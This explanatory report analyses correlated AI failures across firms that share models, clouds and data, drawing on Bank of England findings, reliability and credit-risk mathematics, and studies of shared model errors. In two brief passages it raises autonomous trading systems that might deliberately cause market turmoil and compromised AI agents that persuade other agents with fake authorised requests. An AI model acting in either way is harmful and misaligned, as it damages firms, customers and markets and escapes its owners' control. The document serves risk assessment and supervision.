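# Assessing AI failures that hit many organisations at once

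## What is a correlated AI failure, and why do firm-by-firm checks miss it?

A correlated AI failure is a group of AI failures at several organisations that occur together more often than chance would produce, usually because the organisations have something in common. An organisation that uses an AI model in its own work or products is a deployer, and the company that builds or serves the model is its provider. When many deployers depend on the same model, or on a family of models built on it, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once. Supervisors, insurers and researchers assess this risk largely by working through scenarios. Most of their practical experience comes from finance, cyber security and insurance.

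Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any one year, and the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one firm doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. About ten firms then fail in a typical year. The number falls between four and 16 in roughly 96 years out of 100, and a year with no failures comes about once in 23,000 years.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms run on one model, and that only a single fault in that model can make them fail. The fault occurs in one year out of 100, when all 1,000 firms fail, and no firm fails in the other 99. Such a fault is a common shock, a single event that hits many deployers at the same time.

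Whether the failures are independent or come from a shared fault, the average is ten a year and each firm's chance of failing is 1%. An examiner would therefore find the same 1% in all 1,000 firms' files in both cases. The cases differ in whether firms fail together, which no single firm's file shows. This matters to whoever has to pay. If each failure costs £1 million and a common fund holds £20 million, independent failures would cost more than the fund holds in fewer than one year in 500. With a shared fault, the fund would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and fall £980 million short in the other. Real groups of firms lie somewhere between these extremes, and working out where takes some probability theory.

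Checking contingency plans firm by firm misses the same problem. Each of the 1,000 firms might plan to switch to a second provider if the first goes down. That may work well for one firm on an ordinary day, but if all of them switch on the same morning, the second provider may not have the computing capacity to take them. In a 2026 survey of 196 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, many respondents rated their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace. Only a minority had tested an exit plan, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Respondents also knew much less about AI they had bought than AI they had built: 77% relied on deep technical understanding for their own systems, against 24% for third-party ones. Where they lacked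 that understanding, most relied on contracts and vendors' assurances. If 1,000 firms approve a system because of the same vendor's assurance, their approvals provide no more evidence than that one assurance.

Harm can also arise with no fault anywhere. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) points out that managing weaknesses inside a firm well does not remove weaknesses in the financial system. Firms often lack the information or the incentive to allow for the combined effect of their actions. A fund that sells a falling asset may be acting sensibly, but when hundreds of funds sell together, the price falls further and forces more of them to sell. Checking whether each firm's system works as its owner intended does not reveal these second-round effects, which are the further losses caused by how organisations react to a first shock.

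### The layers that deployers can share

The model is the most visible thing that deployers share, but it isn't the only one. Training data, the material from which a model learns, can carry the same error into models from rival providers. Most deployers reach their models through cloud services, which rent out computing capacity, so one cloud outage could stop several providers' models together. A bug in a software component, such as a free code library, can affect the many products that include it. Information feeds can also be shared, so many systems may read and act on the same false news report, whatever model each one runs.

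European Central Bank researchers concluded in November 2026 that banks and asset managers could share risks even when they use the same AI technology for quite different purposes, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A register that lists credit scoring at one bank and fraud detection at another will therefore make the two look more separate than they are if both use the same technology.

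UK surveys give some measure of how much financial firms share AI suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Two years later, according to Lewis Silkin, the three largest accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships and 54% of relationships for model access. Concentration may well have increased, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. Most of the detailed 2026 findings also come from only the 105 firms that answered in full.

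These percentages also count supplier relationships, not how many firms would stop working if one named provider did. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, comes a little closer to measuring that. It found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms have more than one provider. A second model is a backup if it can take over the first one's work, but it adds another possible point of failure if it does a different job. Backups may stay scarce. A panel of experts convened by the Bank of England expects the ease of replacing a provider to grow more slowly than the use of AI, according to *Bank of England*, a report in the German newspaper Börsen-Zeitung.

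### Two families of event

A shared layer can fail in several ways. In an outage it stops working, and everyone knows within minutes. A silent error is harder to catch because the model keeps giving answers, but they are wrong. If the error makes many lenders underestimate the same risk, they may find out only when the loans go bad. In a compromise, an attacker tampers with the layer, for instance by planting false material in training data. In a withdrawal of access, deployers lose access to a working model, perhaps because the provider has gone bankrupt or a government has ordered it to stop supplying the model. In each case the exposed organisations are those that depend on the failed layer, directly or through a supplier, so in principle somebody could list them.

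A capability jump is a rapid rise in what AI can do that changes the risks of many organisations at once, including those that do not use the new model. This can happen without any system failing. For example, if a new model makes it faster and cheaper for attackers to find flaws in ordinary software, every organisation that runs the software becomes easier to attack, even one that has banned AI from its offices. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks that could spread across borders, called cyber risk from frontier AI (the most advanced models) the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He urged financial institutions and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits many firms, or the technology they share, at the same time (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses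 ‘most immediate concern’*).

The other route is competition. Early in 2026, news of rapid AI progress contributed to a sell-off in software companies' shares, because investors feared AI might displace their products. In a letter to a committee of MPs, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability connects such fears with worries about private lenders that have lent heavily to the software sector (Breeden, 2026). Such a lender can lose money because of a model that neither it nor its borrower has used.

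An inventory of AI systems is a sensible place for an assessor to start when the risk is that something firms share will fail, but it can mislead when the risk is a jump in AI capability. A firm with an empty inventory may still be exposed because it runs old software or has a business that the new model can undercut.

### Four terms, four questions

Assessors use four terms that are easy to confuse. The table applies each to a bank that relies on a shared model to check payments before they go out.

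| Term | Meaning | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Working out the consequences of a described event without first having to state its probability | What would follow if this happened? | The model goes down for three days. Which payments stop, and who is waiting for them? |
| Stress test | An exercise in which organisations calculate or rehearse how they would withstand a prescribed severe scenario | Would we withstand it? | A supervisor sets the three-day outage for every bank. Each works out how many payments its staff could check by hand. |
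| Reverse stress test | Starting from an unacceptable outcome and working back to the events that could cause it | What would it take to bring this about? | A million people go unpaid for a week. Which outages, alone or together, could lead to that? |
| Calibration | Setting the numbers in a model or scenario, usually from past data | How long, how large, how likely? | Why three days, and not three hours or three weeks? |

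A stress test can show how banks might fail together if every bank faces the same event at the same time and somebody combines their answers and checks for conflicts, such as 50 banks all counting on one back-up supplier. If each bank chooses its own scenario and assumes that the rest of the world is running normally, the exercise is another firm-by-firm check, however severe the scenarios are. Scenario analysis can begin before anyone knows the odds. But a supervisor who must decide how much money banks should hold against the event will eventually need numbers, and a new technology has little history from which to estimate them.

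The Bank of England uses these methods together. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended stress tests specific to AI. Breeden replied in April 2026 that the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption, so that its wider stress testing would cover a broad range of plausible outcomes. It was also working to add AI scenarios to tests of the financial sector's cyber defences and operations. These plans add AI to existing exercises rather than create the separate test the committee wanted. By then, a joint taskforce of industry and the authorities had published two severe but plausible scenarios for firms to test themselves against, in which attackers use new AI techniques.

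### The Bank of England's four channels

*Financial Stability in Focus*, from April 2025, describes four channels through which AI could threaten the financial system. It sets out the view of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England's body for risks to the system as a whole.

The first is the use of AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, such as whom to lend to and at what price. If many firms rely on the same open-source component and it contains an unknown bias, they may all misjudge the same borrowers. Losses at several large banks could then reduce lending to everyone else. The Bank of England compares this with the collective mispricing of risk that helped to fuel the 2008 financial crisis.

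Financial markets are the second channel. Trading systems that use the same few models or data sets may take similar positions and rush to sell at the same time. More autonomous systems might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The Bank also says that AI could improve risk management, and that investment products tailored to each client might make portfolios less alike.

The third channel is reliance on AI service providers. An outage of one or several key models could leave many firms unable to make time-critical payments. The Bank's precedent is a non-AI failure in July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike caused IT outages around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services.

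The last concern is the changing cyber threat from outside. AI may make attackers more capable, and a weakness in a widely used model could expose many firms to the same attack. AI also gives defenders better tools, so the Bank called the overall effect uncertain.

Most of the Bank's four channels involve the failure of something shared. Jumps in AI capability could cause harm through the cyber channel, and also indirectly, by disrupting borrowers' business models and so hurting their lenders. The Bank mentioned this indirect route but did not include it in the four. It did not present the list as complete, and the list does not show how far the same channels apply to hospitals, schools or government offices.

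A year later, in April 2026, Breeden wrote that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI, or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), in a way that would present systemic risk, but warned that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly, as firms planned to use more advanced AI. By July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to cyber and operational resilience. The two positions are compatible because the Bank's April assessment was about how financial firms used AI, and more capable attackers increase the danger even if that use doesn't change.

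The report of 26 November 2026 gave much more space to financial risk. Milliken and Seers wrote in a Reuters story, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the companies building the largest AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) gave the Bank's estimate of those companies' total AI-related financial exposure as more than $4 trillion. This danger differs from correlated AI failure, since a lender can lose money on a data centre whose models work perfectly. Financial trouble would lead to a correlated failure if a provider ran out of money and stopped serving its deployers.

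Cyber and operational risks also stood out more than before. The Bank attributed this to progress in AI agents and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report. Milliken and Seers reported that recent outages of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to warn financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software.

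Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still judged the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. Of the firms that answered the 2026 survey in full, 80% had agents that supported human decisions and 46% had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The committee worried that as those limits loosen, agents at different institutions that respond to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than banks or regulators can react. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner asked.

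## How does a shared model change the odds of many losses at once?

The firms in a group of 1,000 may fail independently, fail only together, or share part of their risk. When they share part of it, how bad their worst years get depends on how much they share and how the sharing works. Reliability engineers, bank supervisors and statisticians each have a simple model of partly shared risk, and all three models apply to firms that use the same AI.

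### The beta factor

Engineers have met this problem in safety equipment, where a backup pump is of little use if whatever stops the first pump also stops the second. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear power plants, traces such joint failures to a failure cause and a coupling factor, the condition that lets the cause reach several components. If a provider releases a faulty update of a shared model, the fault is the cause and automatic delivery to every deployer is the coupling factor, and removing either one prevents the joint failure.

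The simplest model of common-cause failure starts with p, the probability that one component fails in a given period. A fraction β of p, called the beta factor, comes from events that hit the whole group, and the rest, (1 − β)p, comes from causes that affect each component separately. Lagos and Ávila (2026) write in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that this is still the default model in engineering standards. They give typical values of β as about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance. These values come from machinery, but organisations that deploy the same AI model also share its design and maintenance, so 10% is not an extreme assumption.

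Take the 1,000 firms again, with p = 1% and β = 10%. The shared event has a probability of βp = 0.1% a year, so it comes about once in 1,000 years, and all 1,000 firms then fail. In every other year each firm fails independently with a probability of 0.9%, which makes about nine failures. The long-run average is

0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 9 ≈ 10 firms a year.

That is almost exactly the average for 1,000 fully independent firms.

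### What a 1-in-200-year measure leaves out

Insurance rules in the EU and the UK set capital by the 1-in-200-year loss, the level that losses exceed in no more than 0.5% of years. People in finance call this kind of measure value at risk. The 1-in-200-year loss is 19 firms when all failures are independent and 18 when a tenth of the risk comes from the shared event.

So, judged by the 1-in-200-year loss, the group that can lose all 1,000 firms at once looks slightly safer. The shared event accounts for a tenth of each firm's risk, which makes years without it a little milder, and it happens too rarely to affect a measure that ignores the worst 0.5% of years. The measure also jumps once the event becomes common enough, from 15 firms when β is 49% to 1,000 when β is 51%.

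Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses over the worst years. If τ is the chosen level, 99.5% in this case, and VaR(u) is the value at risk at level u, then

ES(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × the integral of VaR(u) from u = τ to u = 1.

The worst 0.5% of 1,000 years is five years. One of them has 1,000 failures and the other four have about 19 each, so the average is (1,000 + 4 × 19)/5, or about 215 failures. If the firms failed independently, the average would be about 20.

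Whether an AI system meets a firm's loss limit can depend on how the firm measures losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, simulates an AI agent that serves customers and occasionally makes a large, irreversible payment. Without safeguards, the loss exceeded in only 1 in 100 customer sessions was about $17,000, while the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions was about $166,000. Adding human review and ways to undo mistakes brought the 1-in-100 loss below the firm's $2,500 limit, but the average over the worst 1% never fell below it. Review made irreversible payments rarer, but each one that got through still cost about $80,000. All these numbers are illustrative.

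Expected shortfall also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on how likely the shared event is. If the event came once in 2,000 years instead of once in 1,000, and each firm's risk stayed at 1%, the figure would fall from 215 firms to just under 120. Few records are long enough to tell those two cases apart.

### The one-factor model of credit risk

The beta factor assumes that a shared fault hits either every deployer or none, but a real fault in a shared model might hurt only those that use a certain feature or have weak checks. Banks have long used a more gradual model for loans, in which a recession makes every borrower more likely to default without making all of them default. Nagaraj and Lee trace it to work by Vasicek and Gordy, and it underlies the international Basel rules on bank capital.

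Each firm i has a hidden score, X(i), which measures how well it is coping that year:

X(i) = √r × F + √(1 − r) × ε(i)

F is a factor that all firms share. For deployers of one AI model, it might stand for how well the model suits that year's conditions. ε(i) covers everything specific to firm i, such as its staff and its own checks. F and ε(i) are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The correlation between any two firms' scores is r, which lies between 0 and 1. A firm fails if its score falls below a threshold set so that its overall chance of failing is p.

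Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. The threshold is then Φ⁻¹(p), which is −2.326 for p = 1%. Once F is known, the firms are independent, and each fails with probability

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × F) / √(1 − r) ).

In a large group, the share of firms that fails is very close to this probability. A 1-in-1,000-year value of F is −3.090. With r = 0.2, the calculation for such a year runs as follows:

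- √0.2 × 3.090 = 1.382
- −2.326 + 1.382 = −0.944
- −0.944 / √0.8 = −1.056
- Φ(−1.056) = 14.6%

About 146 of the 1,000 firms fail, compared with 21 in a 1-in-1,000-year event when failures are independent. With r = 0.6 the steps are the same:

- √0.6 × 3.090 = 2.394
- −2.326 + 2.394 = 0.067, before rounding
- 0.067 / √0.4 = 0.106
- Φ(0.106) = 54.2%

More than half of the firms now fail, although each firm's average chance of failing in a year is still 1%. The long-run average is still ten failures a year, so more failures in bad years mean fewer in ordinary ones. A typical year has about five failures at r = 0.2 and none at r = 0.6. A decade with few failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, because strongly correlated firms have more such decades than independent ones.

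Tests of single systems reveal little about the risk of many losses at once. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80 in their simulation, the agent still met every limit set for a single customer session. Correlation changes how bad sessions cluster across a fleet of agents, which limits on a single session don't measure.

### Why adding more firms stops helping

Pooling is the usual remedy for independent risks. An insurer with 1,000 clients has steadier results than one with ten because good and bad surprises partly cancel. When the surprises are correlated, pooling can steady the results only up to a point.

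Let N firms each make an error, such as the amount by which a firm misjudges a loan. Each error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides the total by N²:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks toward zero as N grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so only a lower correlation or smaller individual errors can reduce it. With ρ = 0.1, the average over 1,000 firms varies about as much as the average over ten independent ones.

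*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this floor in the trading decisions of seven language models. It was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. The calculation leaves out the part of each decision that responds correctly to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, since models do no harm by agreeing when they are all right.

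The study also simulated a market and showed that the same similarity can help or hurt. When the language models had a sound signal of an asset's true value, prices moved closer to that value as the models replaced more of the random traders. When every model received the same false commentary, which claimed that the signal was 25–30% too high, pricing errors grew as more models took part, and reached five to seven times the baseline when the models did all the trading. A shared model can therefore perform better than a varied group for years, which encourages more firms to adopt it, and then do more damage when its information is wrong.

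Nagaraj and Lee found a similar limit on how far pooling can lower the cost of covering losses. A single agent needed $2,245 of protection against a 1-in-100 loss. That fell to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when all 256 were built on one model. The amounts are again illustrative, but the reason for the gap is general: pooling cancels only the part of the risk that agents do not share.

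### Groups with the same correlation can have very different tails

Variance and correlation do not determine how bad the worst years are. The table compares 1,000 independent firms with two groups that share risk in different ways. One group faces the all-or-nothing event with β = 10%. The other follows the one-factor model with r = 0.45, chosen so that the two groups match on ordinary measures. The correlation in the second row is between two firms' records of failing or not failing, so it is much lower than r.

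| | Independent | One shared event | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two firms' failures | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Failures in a typical year | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1-in-20-year failures | 15 | 14 | about 50 |
| 1-in-200-year failures | 19 | 18 | about 210 |
| 1-in-2,000-year failures | 22 | 1,000 | about 440 |

The two groups that share risk have the same average number of yearly failures and nearly the same pairwise correlation. Their standard deviations are also close, at about 31 firms, compared with three for the independent group. But the 1-in-200-year loss is more than ten times larger under shared conditions than with the single event, while the 1-in-2,000-year loss is larger with the single event.

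The difference lies in tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to arrive together. If one firm fails, the chance that a second firm fails in the same year is about 11% in both groups. If failures become a hundred times rarer, so that p is 0.01%, while β and r stay the same, the second firm's chance remains about 10% with the shared event, because a tenth of failures still come from an event that hits everyone. In the one-factor model it drops below 2% and keeps falling toward zero as failures get rarer. An assessor who fits the one-factor model to everyday correlations therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the most extreme failures are nearly independent. That would be a bad assumption if the main danger is one fault that disables every copy of a model.

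Engineers find the same problem in systems whose components can fail simultaneously. Lagos and Ávila compared six failure models for a system of 30 components, using a pairwise beta factor of 20% in each so that any two components would fail together equally often. The average number of components lost in the first failure event still ranged from 1.24 to 6.0. In the model with the lowest average, components mostly fail alone, but a rare shock destroys all of them. In the model with the highest, every failure comes from a shock that disables each component with a 20% probability. With a beta factor of 50%, the averages ranged from 1.94 to 15.

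An assessor cannot tell from data on pairs of firms which of these patterns applies. One response is to model the size of the group directly, as the alpha-factor model does. Each number αⱼ in that model is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly j components. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually have plenty of information on how often a single component fails but very little on the alphas. The same is likely to hold for AI, since a deployer can count its own failures but learns about joint ones only by comparing records with others.

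### How failures spread from one system to another

So far, one firm's failure has not made another's more likely, but AI agents that share tools, passwords or data can pass a failure from one to another. For example, an attacker who takes over one agent may use its password to reach another.

Nagaraj and Lee model this with a random network. Let c be the average number of links per agent and q the chance that a compromise crosses a link. Their product, R = cq, is the average number of agents that each compromised agent infects early in an outbreak. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after a few agents however large the fleet is. If R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out early, or it may grow to reach a fixed share S of the fleet.

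An agent escapes a large outbreak only if no compromise reaches it from any neighbour. In a large random network the chance of that is e^(−RS), where e is about 2.718, and it must equal 1 − S, the share that escapes. So S solves

S = 1 − e^(−RS).

At R = 1.2 a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet, at R = 1.6 it reaches 64%, and at R = 2 about 80%. Small changes in R near the threshold therefore matter far more than similar changes well below it. Outbreaks stay small if R rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but if it rises from 0.9 to 1.2, a large outbreak could reach nearly a third of the fleet.

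Owners can keep R low by having fewer links, or by using different models so that an attack on one does not work on the next. They can also divide the fleet into sealed blocks. At R = 2, the largest outbreak from a single starting point reaches 80% of an undivided fleet, but only 20% of a fleet split into four equal blocks. The blocks protect well against an accident that begins in one place, but not against an attacker who can get into all four. The exact threshold also depends on the network being random, and real networks often have a few heavily connected hubs.

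An attack can spread through technical links, but one agent may also persuade another to act by sending it a message that looks like an authorised request. In one example from the monograph, the technical links alone give R = 0.8, which looks safe, but persuasion adds 0.4 and takes the total to 1.2. An audit of passwords and network connections would miss the persuasion route. Adding the two figures is right only if a persuaded agent can then spread the attack by both routes. If it can pass on only the message, a large outbreak needs at least one route to exceed 1 by itself. Neither does here, so this fleet would stay below the threshold.

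### When systems react to one another

Second-round effects need no attack and no fault. Suppose each agent's loss includes a fraction λ of the average loss among the others, perhaps because it copies their trades or sells when they sell. If the average loss without any such reaction would be A, the average with it, L, satisfies L = A + λL, and so

L = A / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.5, reactions double the loss from any shared shock. In a large fleet with no shared shock, a constant λ raises the average loss but doesn't produce exceptionally bad years, because the agents' separate errors average out before the reaction multiplies them.

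Agents that copy one another more under stress can suffer many losses at once even if they share no model. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet in which every agent runs on a different model and no fault is shared. They set λ, the strength of copying, at 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressed. Even in a very large fleet, the average loss is 0.292 over the worst 5% of periods and 0.173 overall, in units where a typical agent's own loss is 0.15. Using different models does not narrow that gap, because the correlation comes from how the agents interact. Splitting the agents into groups that face separate conditions narrows it, but only slowly as groups are added, and a market-wide panic would still reach every group.

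Nobody knows yet whether real AI agents behave this way. The monograph cites herding experiments by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. That suggests λ is low in ordinary conditions. However, models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so λ depends partly on the deployer's instructions. The whole result depends on λ rising under stress, which nobody has tested yet.

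### Can only prevention lower the shared risk?

The monograph's central claim is that only prevention can remove the shared part of the risk, not more agents, better monitoring or faster recovery. The arithmetic above supports part of this. With β = 10%, the shared event wipes out every firm in one of the five worst years in 1,000, so it alone contributes 20% of all firms to expected shortfall at the 99.5% level. Adding firms never brings the total below 20%.

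The claim about monitoring needs more assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee consider a harm that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable payment or a deleted database. Let θ be its size and g the share of agents exposed to a shared shock, which occurs with probability s. An exposed agent causes the harm with probability φ if the shock strikes. Without the shock, or without exposure, the probability is φ₀. Prevention removes a fraction k of the extra risk that the shock brings. In a very large fleet, the expected shortfall per agent at level τ is

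θφ₀ + θ × g × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − k) × s/(1 − τ).

The formula holds when s is no larger than 1 − τ. With illustrative values of θ = 1, φ = 0.5, φ₀ = 0.01, s = 3% and τ = 95%, the formula gives 0.304 for full exposure and no prevention. Either halving the exposed share or preventing half of the extra risk lowers this to 0.157. A bank could prevent harm by blocking its agents from making large irrevocable payments. A provider could reduce exposure by releasing an update to a few deployers first, so that a bad version never reaches them all.

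The model assumes that monitoring acts only after the harm is done, so monitoring does not appear in the formula, and the conclusion that it cannot help with this kind of harm follows from that assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review can replace part of the prevention if reviewers can stop some irreversible actions in time. They describe their result as a claim about how a given system's controls work, to be defended case by case. Many AI failures are also gradual. If a shared model underestimates the risk of certain loans, a lender that notices after one month will make far fewer bad loans than one that notices after a year. Good monitoring would therefore reduce the shared loss, though the lenders would still share the fault.

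The formula also treats the exposed share as fixed and the shock as an accident with a constant probability. If compromised agents can persuade others, exposure spreads, and limiting which agents may contact which can also lower the risk. Attackers, meanwhile, choose their targets, and a model that thousands of firms use is more rewarding to attack. If the model is equally hard to break into however many firms use it, the shared risk can grow with each new deployer.

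None of the monograph's figures comes from a real deployment or market. They show that the mechanisms can work, but they don't estimate how large the effects are. The monograph's analysis of incentives suggests why the problem may persist even where prevention works. A firm that keeps an attack from spreading pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the firms it would have infected. Without outside intervention, firms spend too little on prevention, and those whose failure would spread furthest underspend the most.

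## How often do different AI models fail together?

The formulas for shared risk need the correlation between failures, and researchers have begun to measure it for AI models. Most give many models the same questions and compare which ones each model gets wrong. Fewer have studied AI agents carrying out tasks, simulated markets or real hiring decisions.

### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Much of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to standard multiple-choice questions. One, hosted by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that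 both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance agreement there is lower, at 12.7%, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

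This baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Suppose that of the models that miss a question, 80% choose one option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two of these models choosing independently would agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). A 60% agreement rate could therefore come from the way the questions are written. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match, and counts only agreement above that rate as a sign of similarity.

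The right baseline depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether two models have something unusual in common should adjust for the fact that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. An insurer should not make this adjustment, because a mistake that every model makes causes joint losses whatever its cause.

The 60% agreement rate also doesn't measure how often models fail together. If two models each miss 10% of questions, both could be wrong on 1% of questions or on 10%, and the agreement rate could be the same. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured joint errors directly for 15 frontier models. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mix of largely solved tests and on 6 of 200 harder ones, about 3% of each set. If 15 models each missed a fifth of questions independently, they would all miss the same question about once in 30 billion.

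The study also predicted this rate using the one-factor model from credit risk, fitted to the average correlation between pairs of AI models. The prediction was far too low, even with only one AI model per provider. Matching the observed rate required a correlation of 0.88 for the first set of questions and 0.64 for the second, but the measured averages were 0.46 and 0.38. Part of that gap arises because correlations between hidden scores are higher than correlations between recorded errors. Still, a shortfall is what one would expect if there are some questions that every AI model gets wrong. There were only 16 such questions in the first set and 6 in the second, so a few mistakes in the answer keys would change the result considerably.

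### Why better models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues then looked for what leads two models to make similar mistakes. On Helm, coming from the same company added about two percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than five, and more still if the other model was accurate too. On Hugging Face, where the models are open and their designs are known, coming from the same company added about seven points and sharing a basic architecture about eight, while a standard deviation of accuracy added only one or two. Better models made more similar mistakes on both leaderboards, but accuracy was clearly the bigger influence only on Helm.

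A list of suppliers may not show which models make the same mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

There are several possible reasons why accuracy and similarity go together. Strong models mainly miss questions that are hard or misleading for everybody, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of weak models, which also miss many easy questions, often for reasons of their own. Faulty answer keys would have the same effect, because every capable model would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The models may also really be converging, because companies train them on overlapping data and reward them for similar behaviour.

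If better models share a larger proportion of their errors mainly because only hard questions are left, they can still fail together less often than earlier models did. Suppose two models each miss 20% of questions and half of each one's errors are shared, so both are wrong on 10% of questions. If their successors each miss 5% and share four-fifths of their errors, both are wrong on 4%. A firm that uses one successor to check the other is therefore safer than before, even though the successors look more correlated.

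Faulty answer keys are easier to test for. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same items and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having wrong answers in the key. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not the main cause of the shared errors in this study.

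Ross and colleagues, whose trading study supplied the variance floor described earlier, measured the correlation between models without using an answer key. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the trades. Then they removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, and correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs that did better on general tests. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The variance floor implies an average correlation of just under 0.5.

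The evidence for the finding about providers is limited. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers, so any seven of them include only three pairs with the same provider. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a real effect. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them. Most of the models were small, and newer models have since overtaken the most capable one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

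At least one study found the opposite pattern. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from what the task required. The deviations of the two best performers, versions of Claude and Gemini, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average, perhaps because they all scored badly on most tasks and had little room to differ. This suggests that the link between capability and similarity depends on the task and the scoring, though one dissimilar pair doesn't overturn the leaderboard results.

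### Does using several vendors help?

A deployer worried about shared errors can check one model's answers with a different model, which usually reduces the overlap. In the study of numerical estimates, errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. The study detected no further reduction when the second model came from a different family.

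Even at a correlation of 0.59, extra models add very little independent information. By the variance formula given earlier, the average of 30 such models is about as reliable as the average of 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that number above about 1.7.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges, models that decide which of two responses is better, also tend to make the same errors. Six frontier judges had an average error correlation of 0.44, so together they were worth about 1.9 independent judges. Judges from different providers were no more independent than judges from the same provider. The correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. But when the study paired a frontier judge with an open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07.

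On this evidence, two leading models from rival companies may be worse at catching each other's mistakes than a leading model paired with a weaker, quite different one. But the weaker model makes more mistakes, and someone has to resolve the extra disagreements. Those extra mistakes may also explain part of the low correlation, since two models' errors cannot match closely if one model makes many more than the other.

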